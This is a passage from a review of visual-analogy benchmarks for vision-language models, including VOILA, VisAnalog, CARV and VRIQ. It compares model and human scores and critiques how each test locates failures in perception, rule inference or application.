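| Arithmetic | The number rises or falls from A to B | The number in C, plus or minus the same amount | Number |
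| Distraction | A, B and C all differ, or the arithmetic gives less than one | Anything | Number, subject, action |

At least one property in every problem must follow the change or arithmetic rule. If *p* of the three properties do so, there are 3!/(*p*!(3 − *p*)!) ways to choose them, and each remaining property is either stable or a distraction. The number of structures with *p* changing properties is therefore

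2³⁻ᵖ × 3!/(*p*!(3 − *p*)!),

which gives 12 for one changing property, 6 for two and 1 for three, or 19 altogether. Without distractions, seven structures remain. Yilmaz and colleagues tested about 10,000 problems covering all 19 structures and about 3,600 covering only the seven, with equal numbers for each structure.

Here is a problem with one distraction:

| Property | A | B | C | Rule | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
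| Number | Two | Three | One | Arithmetic: add one | Two |
| Subject | Dogs | Monkeys | Hamster | Distraction | Any |
| Action | Walking | Reading | Walking | Change | Reading |

D should show two subjects of any kind reading. Someone new to the test might well answer "two hamsters reading", reasoning that a change from dogs to monkeys gives no reason to replace a hamster. VOILA instructs the model to write "any" instead of "hamsters".

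VOILA's rules prevent a shortcut that VASR allows, combining B with C and ignoring A. In VOILA, B and C supply the possible values, but only A shows which to use. A solver who always takes the subject and action from B and the number from C solves one of the seven structures without distractions, or 14%. Across all 19 structures, the same method solves one in 19, or about 5%, plus any credit the grader gives on distractions.

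### Where the models lost the thread

In VOILA, the model first describes the three pictures, then states what changed and what stayed the same from A to B, then says what D contains. Models that can generate images also draw D. The researchers added the model's answer from each stage to the instruction for the next, a method called least-to-most prompting. An answer counts as correct only if the number, subject and action are all correct.

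The table gives the percentages for the models that Yilmaz and colleagues tested in the most detail. The scores for the description and relation stages are from the set with distractions, and were similar without them.

| Model and input | Describes the pictures | Identifies the relations | Says what D contains, with distractions | Says what D contains, without distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
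| GPT-4o, separate images | 78.9 | 42.8 | 6.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o, one collage | 65.4 | 24.9 | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.2, one collage | 68.3 | 29.0 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, separate images | 77.8 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, one collage | 48.4 | 12.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| CogVLM2, one collage | 56.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| People | – | – | 71.4 | 69.7 |

GPT-4o's 29% is about twice the 14% that the fixed recipe would score. All other scores in the last column are below 14%, except those of humans and GPT-4o with a collage. When GPT-4o also had to draw its answer, its score fell from 29.0% to 20.8% without distractions and from 6.4% to 4.9% with them.

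GPT-4o's accuracy on the number in D fell from 66% to 34% with distractions, even though a problem should be easier when any value is acceptable for one of the properties. This suggests that a model usually lost the point if it named a particular value instead of writing "any". The extra rule seems to have hurt GPT-4o even on problems without distractions. If it had kept its 29% on the seven structures without distractions and failed every problem in the other 12, it would have scored about 11% on the full set, but it scored 6.4%.

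Llama 3.2 is the only model that did better with distractions than without. Yilmaz and colleagues found that it applied the distraction rule better than the others, especially for number. But it may have written "any", marking an attribute as irrelevant, too often. The number is a distraction in five of the 19 structures, so a model that always called it irrelevant would get 26% of the numbers right with distractions and none without. Llama 3.2 got 30% with distractions and 15% without. Its lead over GPT-4o on the harder set, with distractions, is therefore doubtful evidence of better reasoning.

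### Collages, captions and correct intermediate answers

GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL both lost a large share of their accuracy at every stage when the three pictures were joined into one collage. Yilmaz and colleagues suspect that the collage leaves too few pixels for each picture. LLaVA-OneVision, which has a method for handling large images in detail, lost much less, describing 53% of the pictures correctly in a collage and 57% separately. Llama 3.2 scored its 13% on collages, while GPT-4o scored its 6% on separate images, so the comparison, if anything, understates Llama's lead. In KiVA, o1 also did better with separate images on colour, size and number, but not on rotation or reflection, where something else evidently causes the difficulty.

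Replacing the pictures with text descriptions had a larger effect. In a version without distractions, GPT-4o, which had to answer directly and without an explanation of the rules, scored 22% with images and 49% with text. More than half of its errors remained even without images. Some of these may not be reasoning errors, because without the rules it isn't always possible to tell adding from doubling. GPT-4o did worse on problems with arithmetic, and worst when all three properties changed at once.

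Yilmaz and colleagues then returned to the set with distractions and supplied correct answers to intermediate steps. Given correct descriptions of the pictures, GPT-4o identified 97% of the relations, up from 43%. It could compare two short descriptions but could not reliably produce them, particularly for actions, which it got right in only 82% of pictures, compared with at least 97% for numbers and subjects.

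That doesn't account for the whole loss. If each description is right 79% of the time, both descriptions in a source pair should be right about 62% of the time, well above 43%. One possible reason is inconsistent wording. If a model describes one picture as "walking" and the next as "strolling", both descriptions are acceptable, but together they suggest a change that isn't there.

Supplying the correct relations raised the final score only from 6% to 17%. Misreading C can't explain most of the remaining failures, since GPT-4o described about four in five pictures correctly. Given correct descriptions, a few lines of code following the table of rules would solve every problem. GPT-4o had much the same rules in its instructions but did not apply them reliably. This is a more direct sign than anything in KiVA that it has trouble applying relations. However, 12 of the 19 structures contain a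 distraction, so the 17% also reflects how well GPT-4o followed the instruction to write "any".

Breaking the task into stages helped. Without distractions, GPT-4o scored 29.0% with the staged instructions and 16.9% when it had to answer at once. With distractions, the scores were 6.4% and 0.9%.

### Who marks an open answer, and why people scored 70%

Open-ended answers need a grader that can recognize different wordings, because a model may write "a pair of pups" where the answer key has "two dogs". Yilmaz and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, so it graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. They compared its grades with human judgments on 50 problems and 180 responses. On complete answers, GPT-4o and the human graders agreed 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the stage.

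That agreement is only limited evidence that GPT-4o marked accurately. If most of the answers in the sample were wrong, as they were in the full test, a marker that rejected everything would also have agreed with people most of the time. When judging what D contains, GPT-4o wrongly accepted two of 50 answers and wrongly rejected two. Wrongly accepting 4% of answers would be a serious problem for scores of 4% or 6%, but the rate must have been lower for some models, since several scored below 1%. The scores for separate properties are less reliable, because GPT-4o and people agreed on only 76% to 78% of these at the same stage.

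Drawn answers are scored by asking GPT-4o about the number, subject and action in the generated picture. Any weakness in its vision therefore affects the score as well as the answer. This includes its difficulty with actions, which it often misread in the problems.

Requiring all three properties to be correct lowers every score, including the human one. People got the number right 93.6% of the time with distractions, the subject 82.3% and the action 91.4%. If errors on the three were independent, all would be right in

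0.936 × 0.823 × 0.914 = 70%

of cases, and the actual figure was 71%. So people were right about nine times in ten on a single property. Without distractions, they averaged about 90% per property and GPT-4o about 60%. The gap of 30 points is large but smaller than the 41 points between their overall scores. With distractions, GPT-4o's average per property was only 35%.

People were least accurate on the subject. Unclear pictures are an unlikely reason, since GPT-4o named 97% of the subjects correctly. More likely, some of the participants, who were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, misapplied the rules or answered carelessly. They solved 440 problems in all, after seeing instructions and two examples. They picked each property from a list, so their answers were not fully open-ended. When GPT-4o received two worked examples and the same kind of list, it scored 6.8% with distractions,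 almost the same as with the staged instructions. The difference in format therefore explains little of the gap between its score and people's.

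## Combining several changes in one analogy

GPT-4o did worst on VOILA when the number, the subject and the action all changed at once. Two tests from 2026 focus on such combinations. In VisAnalog, a computer applies up to four edits to a photograph. In CARV (Compositional Analogical Reasoning in Vision), two source pairs show different changes and the solver has to combine them. Both teams also tried to find the step where models go wrong, and reached different conclusions.

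### Up to four edits to a photograph

Li and colleagues start with two unrelated photographs, A and C, and apply the same edits to both to produce B and D. They use each edit at most once, in a fixed order: zoom to the central 80% of the picture, swap two quarters, rotate it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, flip it horizontally or vertically, and shift every colour around the colour wheel by one of the same three angles (at 180 degrees, red becomes cyan).

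The model sees A, B and C, then answers a multiple-choice question about the hidden D. In one question about the lettering on an aeroplane, two options place the lettering upside down and mirrored in the bottom-right quarter, and differ only in its colour, blue or gold. A solver who follows every edit except the colour shift will choose the wrong colour.

The instructions list the possible edits and their order, so the model only has to work out which ones were used. Combining edits still leaves many possibilities to search. There are 15 single edits, counting each angle and each pair of quarters separately, but 252 sequences of four. Some sequences have the same effect as a shorter one. For example, a half turn followed by a left-right flip gives the same picture as one top-bottom flip.

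Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from C, D and the list of edits. The wrong options describe what a solver would expect to see after skipping an edit or applying the edits wrongly. Annotators removed ambiguous items, and the researchers then showed D itself to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. They kept a question only if at least one model answered it correctly, which left 617. Random guessing would score 25%.

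| Solver | One edit | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 59.7% | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.4% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.3% | 32.1% | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.8% | 39.6% | 43.3% | 52.0% |

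These percentages are consistent with a split of 226 questions with one edit, 159 with two, 157 with three and 75 with four. A score based on 75 questions has a standard error of about five points, so every model except Qwen2.5-VL-72B is indistinguishable from guessing on questions with four edits.

Most of the large fall in o3's scores could come from ordinary errors on individual edits adding up, without any special difficulty with combinations. If o3 handled each edit correctly 77.4% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 0.774⁴ = 36% of cases. The actual figure is slightly lower.

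Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy doesn't decline steadily as edits are added, and it does as well with four edits as with one. This may be partly because the model was also used to filter the questions. The filter kept questions that Qwen answered correctly, including any it got right only because it happened to prefer the correct option, and that preference would help it again when D was hidden. The filter is unlikely to explain the whole result, since Llama's answer could also keep a question in the set and the same filter applied to every number of edits.

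The human scores come from 40 questions, ten for each number of edits. Two annotators answered them separately and then settled their disagreements, so 90% means that nine of their ten agreed answers were correct. Ten questions are enough to show that people do better than o3 with four edits. The result for one edit is less conclusive, since a solver with o3's accuracy would get ten out of ten about 8% of the time.

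### Showing the right picture, or the wrong one

One control helps explain the low scores. When Li and colleagues let the models see image D, accuracy was often above 80%, so most of the questions are answerable when the image is visible. The filter guarantees some of this accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but not for o3 or Gemini.

The other control replaced D with C, the unedited photograph, and accuracy fell to chance or below. Scores below chance make sense because an option that describes a skipped edit will often match C. A model therefore can't do well by getting the answer from C.

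Neither control rules out a guess from the options alone. If each wrong option leaves out one edit, it still gets the other details right, so a model could find the answer by choosing the option with the most common colour, orientation and position, as in the original RAVEN. The models' low scores suggest that they rarely benefited from such a pattern. But the paper doesn't report a run without any pictures, which would show how much the options reveal.

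### The inference gap and the application gap

To find out where the models fail, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the model sees only C and receives the exact list of edits in words. It no longer has to infer anything from A and B, but it still has to imagine the result. They then define two gaps:

inference gap = accuracy when told the edits − accuracy from A, B and C

application gap = accuracy when shown D − accuracy when told the edits

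On questions with one edit, InternVL3.5-38B scored 51.3% when it had to infer the edit from the pictures and 70.8% when it was told the edit, an inference gap of 19.5 points. It scored about 80.5% when shown D, the correct picture, which leaves an application gap of 9.7 points. It got the remaining questions, about 19.5%, wrong even when shown D.

| Model and number of edits | From A, B and C | Told the edits | Shown D | Inference gap | Application gap |
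|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B, one | 51.3% | 70.8% | 80.5% | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, two | 32.1% | 70.4% | 79.2% | 38.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, three | 21.7% | 62.4% | 77.7% | 40.8 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, four | 26.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one | 58.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, two | 34.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, three | 29.3% | 61.8% | 68.2% | 32.5 | 6.4 |
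| Qwen3-VL-8B, four | 30.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that inference is the main bottleneck. The evidence for this is clear when an analogy combines two or three edits, and the method may underestimate inference failures. If a model can neither infer the edits nor apply them, telling it the edits doesn't help, so the failure counts towards the application gap.

The conclusion is much weaker with four edits, because InternVL's two gaps are equal. The inference gap shrinks mainly because accuracy from the pictures has already reached chance and can't fall much further, while accuracy with the edits supplied keeps dropping. The diagnosis also rests on two open models. With one edit, o3 working from the pictures did better than either of them did when given the edit, so o3's errors may have a different mix of causes.

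### Adding, sharing and subtracting changes

CARV's scenes are much plainer. Du and colleagues produced the pictures by editing photographs with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Each shows one or two copies of an everyday item on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair, which is plain wood, red or blue. With nine kinds of item, there are 9 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 432 possible scenes.

A problem contains two source pairs and a picture C, and the solver writes a caption for the missing D. Suppose the pairs are these:

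- one bottle on a wooden table becomes two bottles on a red table
- one bowl on a wooden chair becomes one bowl under a red chair

The changes in the bottle pair are *T*₁ = {one → two, wood → red}, and those in the bowl pair are *T*₂ = {wood → red, on → under}. If C shows one cup on a wooden table, the answer depends on the operation that the instructions specify:

| Operation | Changes to make | D |
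|---|---|---|
| Union, *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ | One → two, wood → red, on → under | Two cups under a red table |
| Intersection, *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ | Wood → red | One cup on a red table |
| Difference, *T*₁ \ *T*₂ | One → two | Two cups on a wooden table |

In the set notation, each change is a member of the set, and an absence of change adds nothing. Not every solver applies this rule. In one problem, a model detected that two knives became one in one pair and stayed two in the other. Its answer for the union was "at most two knives", as if the unchanged number were a competing instruction.

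Of the set's 5,500 problems, 500 are ordinary analogies with a single source pair, included for comparison. In some of the combined problems, both source pairs start from the same picture, which is also C. In others, such as the one with the bottle, the bowl and the cup, all three starting pictures differ. The table gives some of the scores, and "same" and "different" refer to these starting pictures.

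| Solver | Single pair | Union, same | Intersection, same | Difference, same | Union, different | Intersection, different | Difference, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 73.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 51.6% | 62.8% | 59.4% | 40.4% | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 49.4% | 60.2% | 41.4% | 37.4% | 64.2% | 33.2% |
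| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.7% | 33.6% | 56.8% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 59.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 27.2% | 34.0% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 36.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.8% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| People | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract contrasts human performance with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 40.4% on unions from different pictures, the hardest operation. GPT-5.1 did better on the same problems, scoring 51.0%. The human score of 100% comes from three participants, so it shows that the problems are solvable but not how often a typical person would make a mistake.

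A union contains two source pairs, so a solver can misread either change. If GPT-5.1 read each pair as accurately as it read a single one, and its errors were independent, it would solve 0.812² = 66% of the unions. It solved 64.6% when the starting pictures were the same, so combining the changes seems to have added almost no difficulty beyond that of reading two pairs. When the pictures were different, it scored 15 points below the estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below its own estimate of 63% in both cases.

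Du and colleagues conclude that models generally struggle when the starting pictures differ. This is true of unions, but most of the models in the table did slightly better on intersections when the pictures differed. Perhaps a change shared by two pairs is easier to notice when the pairs look different than when they are nearly identical.

Leaving out a change can also be hard when a model has to draw the result. In *SIA*, Alimohammadi, Izadpanah and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that receives one source pair with two to four edits, such as a new logo, expression and background, and applies only the edits the user selects. They found that deleting an unwanted edit from the written instructions wasn't enough, because the generator could still copy it from B. The task resembles CARV's difference operation, except that the instructions in *SIA* name every edit, so the generator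 doesn't have to infer any.

### Splitting a change into its parts

To find where models fail, Du and colleagues had them work through four stages. The model describes the pictures and how they differ (perception), lists the separate changes (decomposition), carries out the set operation (composition), and captions D (application). GPT-5.1 then compared each response with the correct intermediate answers and marked the first stage with an error. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 82% of 120 responses.

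Closed models failed mostly at decomposition, while open models failed mostly at perception. When each source pair contained three or four changes instead of two, accuracy fell and decomposition accounted for a growing share of the failures. Du and colleagues conclude that models notice the changes but have trouble turning them into symbolic rules.

The marking instructions make this harder to interpret. To be marked correct, a decomposition had to use a fixed form in which a general property changes from one value to another. "Object position changes from on to under" was acceptable, but "position of the cup changes from on to under" was not. One model's answer, that the toilet paper "moves from the floor to the top of the chair", was counted as a decomposition failure even though it describes the change accurately.

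Du and colleagues used 100 unions to test the effect of the format. In one condition, models described the changes in their own words, and in another they received the correct list of changes.

| Model | Fixed form | Own words | Given the list of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 51% | 86% |

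Free wording closed 18 of the 34 points between the fixed form and the supplied list for GPT-5.1, and 13 of 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o gained relatively little from it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing. Decomposition is therefore a real difficulty, but the required wording accounted for over half of the gap for two of the four models. For those two, the format had more than the slight effect that the paper infers.

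The same table casts doubt on the main scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of these unions, compared with 40% to 52% in the main results. In another experiment on unions, it scored 82% and 91%, and GPT-5.1 scored 85% and 88%. Du and colleagues don't explain the difference. It can't be chance variation between runs, because four repeated runs on 200 unions gave nearly the same scores. The staged instructions may have helped a great deal. They specify, for instance, that "under" means directly below and that an unchanged property doesn't count in a union. If so, the 40.4% score partly measures how well a model performs with short instructions.

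### Why the tests disagree about the weak stage

Du et al. cite Yiu et al. and Yilmaz et al. as finding that models struggle more with applying a change than with identifying it. Li et al. found that identifying the change was harder for models than applying it. Du et al. themselves locate the problem in the step from seeing a change to stating it as a rule.

VOILA's results on the set without distractions resolve part of the conflict. On that set, GPT-4o described 78.5% of the pictures correctly, identified 38.6% of the relations, and gave 29.0% correct answers. It lost about 40 points at the relation stage and fewer than 10 afterwards. Its accuracy falls steeply at the last stage only on the set with distractions, where the right answer for some properties is "any". On ordinary analogies, VOILA's results suggest that the main difficulty is inferring the relation, as VisAnalog's do.

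Comparing what happens when researchers supply the relation is also informative:

| Test and model | What the model still has to do | Without help | Told the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOILA with distractions, GPT-4o | State three properties, or "any" | 6% | 17% |
| VisAnalog with one edit, InternVL3.5-38B | Imagine an edited photograph | 51% | 71% |
| VisAnalog with four edits, InternVL3.5-38B | Imagine an edited photograph | 27% | 53% |
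| CARV unions in own words, GPT-4o | Combine changes and write a caption | 51% | 86% |
| CARV unions in own words, GPT-5.1 | Combine changes and write a caption | 78% | 94% |

GPT-4o scores 17% in one of these tests and 86% in another. Since the model is the same, most of the gap must come from the task and the rules for answering. "Application" involves different work in each test. In CARV, it means replacing a word or two in a short description, such as "wooden" with "red". In VisAnalog, it means keeping track of where everything in a photograph goes, which becomes harder with each edit. In KiVA, it includes reading three more pairs of pictures.

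In CARV, the newer GPT-5.1 was 27 points ahead of GPT-4o when both had to find the changes themselves, but only 8 points ahead when both were given the changes. The gap shrank partly because of a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o already scored 86% when given the changes. Still, GPT-5.1's advantage was mainly in finding the changes in the images. There seem to be no scores for newer models on VisAnalog or CARV, so it is unknown whether this trend has continued.

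*StemBind* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a related test with 2,298 abstract puzzles. For each puzzle, models answer questions about what it shows, answer a question about its rule, and solve the puzzle itself. GPT-5.4 chose the correct rule 60.1% of the time but solved only 31.8% of the puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.2% and 30.7%. Across a group of open models, a model that answered the rule question and all the perception questions correctly still got the puzzle wrong 51% of the time.

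He et al. locate the failure in mapping, the stage in Sternberg's account where the solver works out which elements of C correspond to which elements of A. VisAnalog barely requires mapping, because a whole photograph can be rotated without matching its elements to another's, and CARV requires only easy matches, such as a bottle with a cup. Neither benchmark tests mapping enough to reveal a weakness in it.

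Their evidence is mixed, however. Supplying the mapping helped every Qwen3.5 model more than supplying any earlier stage, but the two larger Gemma 4 models gained most from being told the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 35.9% of the puzzles but answered 24.3% of the rule questions correctly, which is odd if the rule question measures a step toward the solution. Letting models reason at length lowered their puzzle scores in all ten comparisons. In CARV, by contrast, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.7% on single analogies, while the ordinary version scored 4.8%.

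Instructions to reason in a particular way also have mixed effects. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to the generation of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles adapted from intelligence tests. People averaged 80%, while the best models stayed below 50%. Structured instructions helped models find abstract rules but consistently hurt them on mental rotation, paper folding and fitting shapes together. This difference may explain why working in stages helped so much in CARV, where every step can be put into words. The same method might do little for VisAnalog's rotations and swapped quarters, or even make results worse.

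Answer format has its own effect, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Thinking in Pictures* by keeping the problems the same. They gave systems 200 visual reasoning problems, including geometric and attribute analogies, and had them draw the answers under three conditions: directly, from a written answer produced beforehand, or from a correct description. The scores are ratings out of 100.

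| System | Drawn directly | Drawn from its own written answer | Drawn from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| BAGEL | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Emu3.5-Image | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 37.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 |

Even when given a correct description of the answer, no system scored above 64, so many apparent failures to apply a relation are failures to draw. The two systems that use Qwen3.5 worked from the same written answers, yet the correct description raised one system's score by 19 points and the other's by less than 2. Liu and colleagues also found that, on 4.5% to 9.9% of the problems, depending on the system, a system could do each part of the task separately but not both together. It solved these problems in writing and could draw the answer when given the correct description, but got them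 wrong when it had to draw the answer directly.

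## Whether the difficulty lies in seeing the objects or in relating them

A solver can fail a visual analogy because it misreads the pictures, even if it reasons faultlessly about what it thinks it saw. Several results suggest that this happens, including GPT-4o's much higher score on VOILA when text replaced the images. One kind of misreading is especially damaging to relations, because it can occur even when the solver identifies every colour and shape in the picture correctly.

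### Which colour belongs to which shape

A picture of a red square and a green circle contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a green square and a red circle. A solver that registers only which features are present can't tell the two apart. Keeping each feature attached to its own object is called binding, and psychologists call the question of how the brain does this the binding problem. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people attend to one location at a time and combine the features they find there. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that vision-language models have no such explicit step because they process all parts of an image in parallel.

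Suppose the solver of a puzzle must pick which of two target pairs has the same relations as the source pair, and the only relations are whether the two objects in a pair share a colour and whether they share a shape.

| Pair | In the picture | After a binding error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Blue star, blue heart | Blue star, blue heart |
| Target 1 | Red circle, red square | Red circle, green square |
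| Target 2 | Green triangle, red cross | Red triangle, red cross |

The source objects have the same colour and different shapes, so Target 1 is correct. In the last column, the solver exchanged the colours of the square and the triangle, so Target 2 looks correct. An exchange within a pair wouldn't affect the answer, because it can't change whether the two colours match. Putting each pair in its own image should prevent most mix-ups between pairs, which are the only ones that matter.

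### The same pairs in one image or in three

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tried this with 200 such puzzles, made from eight shapes and eight colours. They showed the three pairs either together in one image or in three separate images. The wrong target always shared one of the two relations with the source, and chance accuracy was 50%. They also asked the models to name one feature of one object, to list all the features, and to state the relations within a pair. Each table cell gives the accuracy with one image, then with three.

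| Model | Analogy | Relations within a pair | All features | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% → 99% | 80% → 91% | 85% → 100% | 95% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 100% | 86% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% → 60% | 84% → 89% | 100% → 100% | 81% → 83% |

GPT-4V is the clearest case, because its errors on the analogies fell from 9% to 1% when only the layout changed. The objects, relations and question stayed the same, so an inability to compare relations can't explain the errors that disappeared.

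Gemini, by contrast, listed all the features perfectly in both layouts but chose the right target only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and its gain from separate images is within the margin of error. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on visual analogies because they have trouble with scenes of several objects. That explanation fits GPT-4V better than Gemini, even though GPT-4V did well and Gemini was the only model that did badly.

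The additional questions don't work as steps towards the answer either. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude all got more analogies right in the single image than questions about relations, so those questions must have had some difficulty of their own.

Besides preventing mix-ups, splitting the image tells the solver which objects form a pair, and it may show each object in more detail. The paper's other experiments give better evidence for binding. When the models looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number grew. When the target was the only green object, they were always right, even with 50 others around it, so crowding alone doesn't explain the errors. Models also made more mistakes describing a scene when more of its objects shared features. For instance, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow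 triangle could report a yellow X.

A later paper, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), looked inside vision-language models and found that they keep track of objects by their locations. It traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down the coordinates of each object before answering. After training on images with up to ten objects, the model could also count 11 to 15, while a version trained to answer directly fell to 0% accuracy on these larger counts. This second paper tested counting and visual search but not analogies.

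Binding may also limit the methods that add and subtract embeddings. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), the single vector a vision network uses to summarize an image holds less than half of the information about which features belong together. The difference between two such vectors might show that a monkey has appeared but not what it is doing.

### VRIQ: two sets of puzzles that aren't quite twins

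If the difficulty lies in seeing the objects, the type of image should matter. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) compares 788 abstract puzzles with 603 that use natural images, some photographed and some generated. Both sets have the same five categories: three-dimensional visualization, figure rotation, matrices, odd one out, and sequences. None of these categories has the form A:B::C:D, though matrices come closest. Every puzzle has four answer options.

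| Solver | Matrices, abstract | Matrices, natural | All categories, abstract | All categories, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3% | 96.7% | 90.3% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1% | 80.1% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 86.3% | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3% | 89.7% | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 62.3% | 30.3% | 54.3% |
| Average of 17 weaker models, including GPT-4o | 28.9% | 46.0% | 26.8% | 41.3% |

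Natural images look much easier for nearly every model, but the researchers matched the two sets only by category, and the individual puzzles don't share rules. Many abstract puzzles come from aptitude tests and civil-service exams, while the researchers wrote the natural ones themselves. One natural puzzle shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the answer is an adult frog. Anyone who knows the life cycle can solve it without working out an abstract rule. The abstract puzzles are also harder for people, who made errors on about 10% of them and 2% of the natural ones. Models gain more than people do on the natural set, but either the familiar content or the type of image could explain that.

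GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be the exception, but only because of figure rotation, where it scored 84.8% on abstract puzzles and 35.1% on natural ones. Across the other four categories, it averaged about 67% on abstract puzzles and 75% on natural ones. It could also write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, while the other commercial models were limited to 1,024. Claude and Gemini may have run out of tokens on puzzles that needed long reasoning, which could have lowered their abstract scores in particular.

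### Right description, wrong answer

To separate seeing from reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose 209 natural puzzles that they could describe without giving away the rule. In a single response, a model described the puzzle and then solved it. GPT-5.2 compared each description with a human-checked one, and its verdicts agreed with human judgments 93% of the time. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the paper's counts.

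| Model | Puzzles solved | Descriptions correct | Solved, with a correct description | Solved, with a faulty description | Share of wrong answers that had a correct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% | 84% |
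| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% | 84% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes described everything correctly and still failed, Claude on 16 of the 209 puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol on 21. The last column's rise from 8% to 84% is weaker evidence that reasoning accounts for more of the errors as models learn to see. For the two small models, a faulty description goes with guessing, but for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol it made no difference to the answer. These two models evidently saw more than they wrote down, or left out details that didn't matter. About 85% of all their descriptions were correct, so it is unsurprising that about 85% of their wrong answers came with correct descriptions. The researchers also warn against treating a faulty description as a reliable sign of a failure to see.

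Supplying the checked description helped most where the model's own descriptions had been poor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 38.3% to 66.7% on sequences, while GPT-4o gained only two to six points per category and still missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles. The researchers didn't test the two newest models this way.

Other studies attribute far more failures to perception. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examined models' reasoning on puzzles made of coloured grids and drawn shapes, and traced about 80% of failures to misread images. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports that models reasoned well about text descriptions of natural images but scored close to chance on most tasks when given the images instead. These findings disagree with VRIQ less than they seem to, because the puzzles differ in how much they depend on accurate perception. Puzzles that are easy to put into words, like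 the 209 from VRIQ, depend on it little, whereas one misread cell can lead to a wrong answer on a grid puzzle.

Seeing and reasoning are hard to separate in rotation puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 could run code to crop and turn the images, its score on VRIQ's natural rotation puzzles rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. The tool gave the model an image of the rotated object, so it didn't have to infer how the object would look, but it also gave the model more computation.

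### What MMR-Life counts as an analogy

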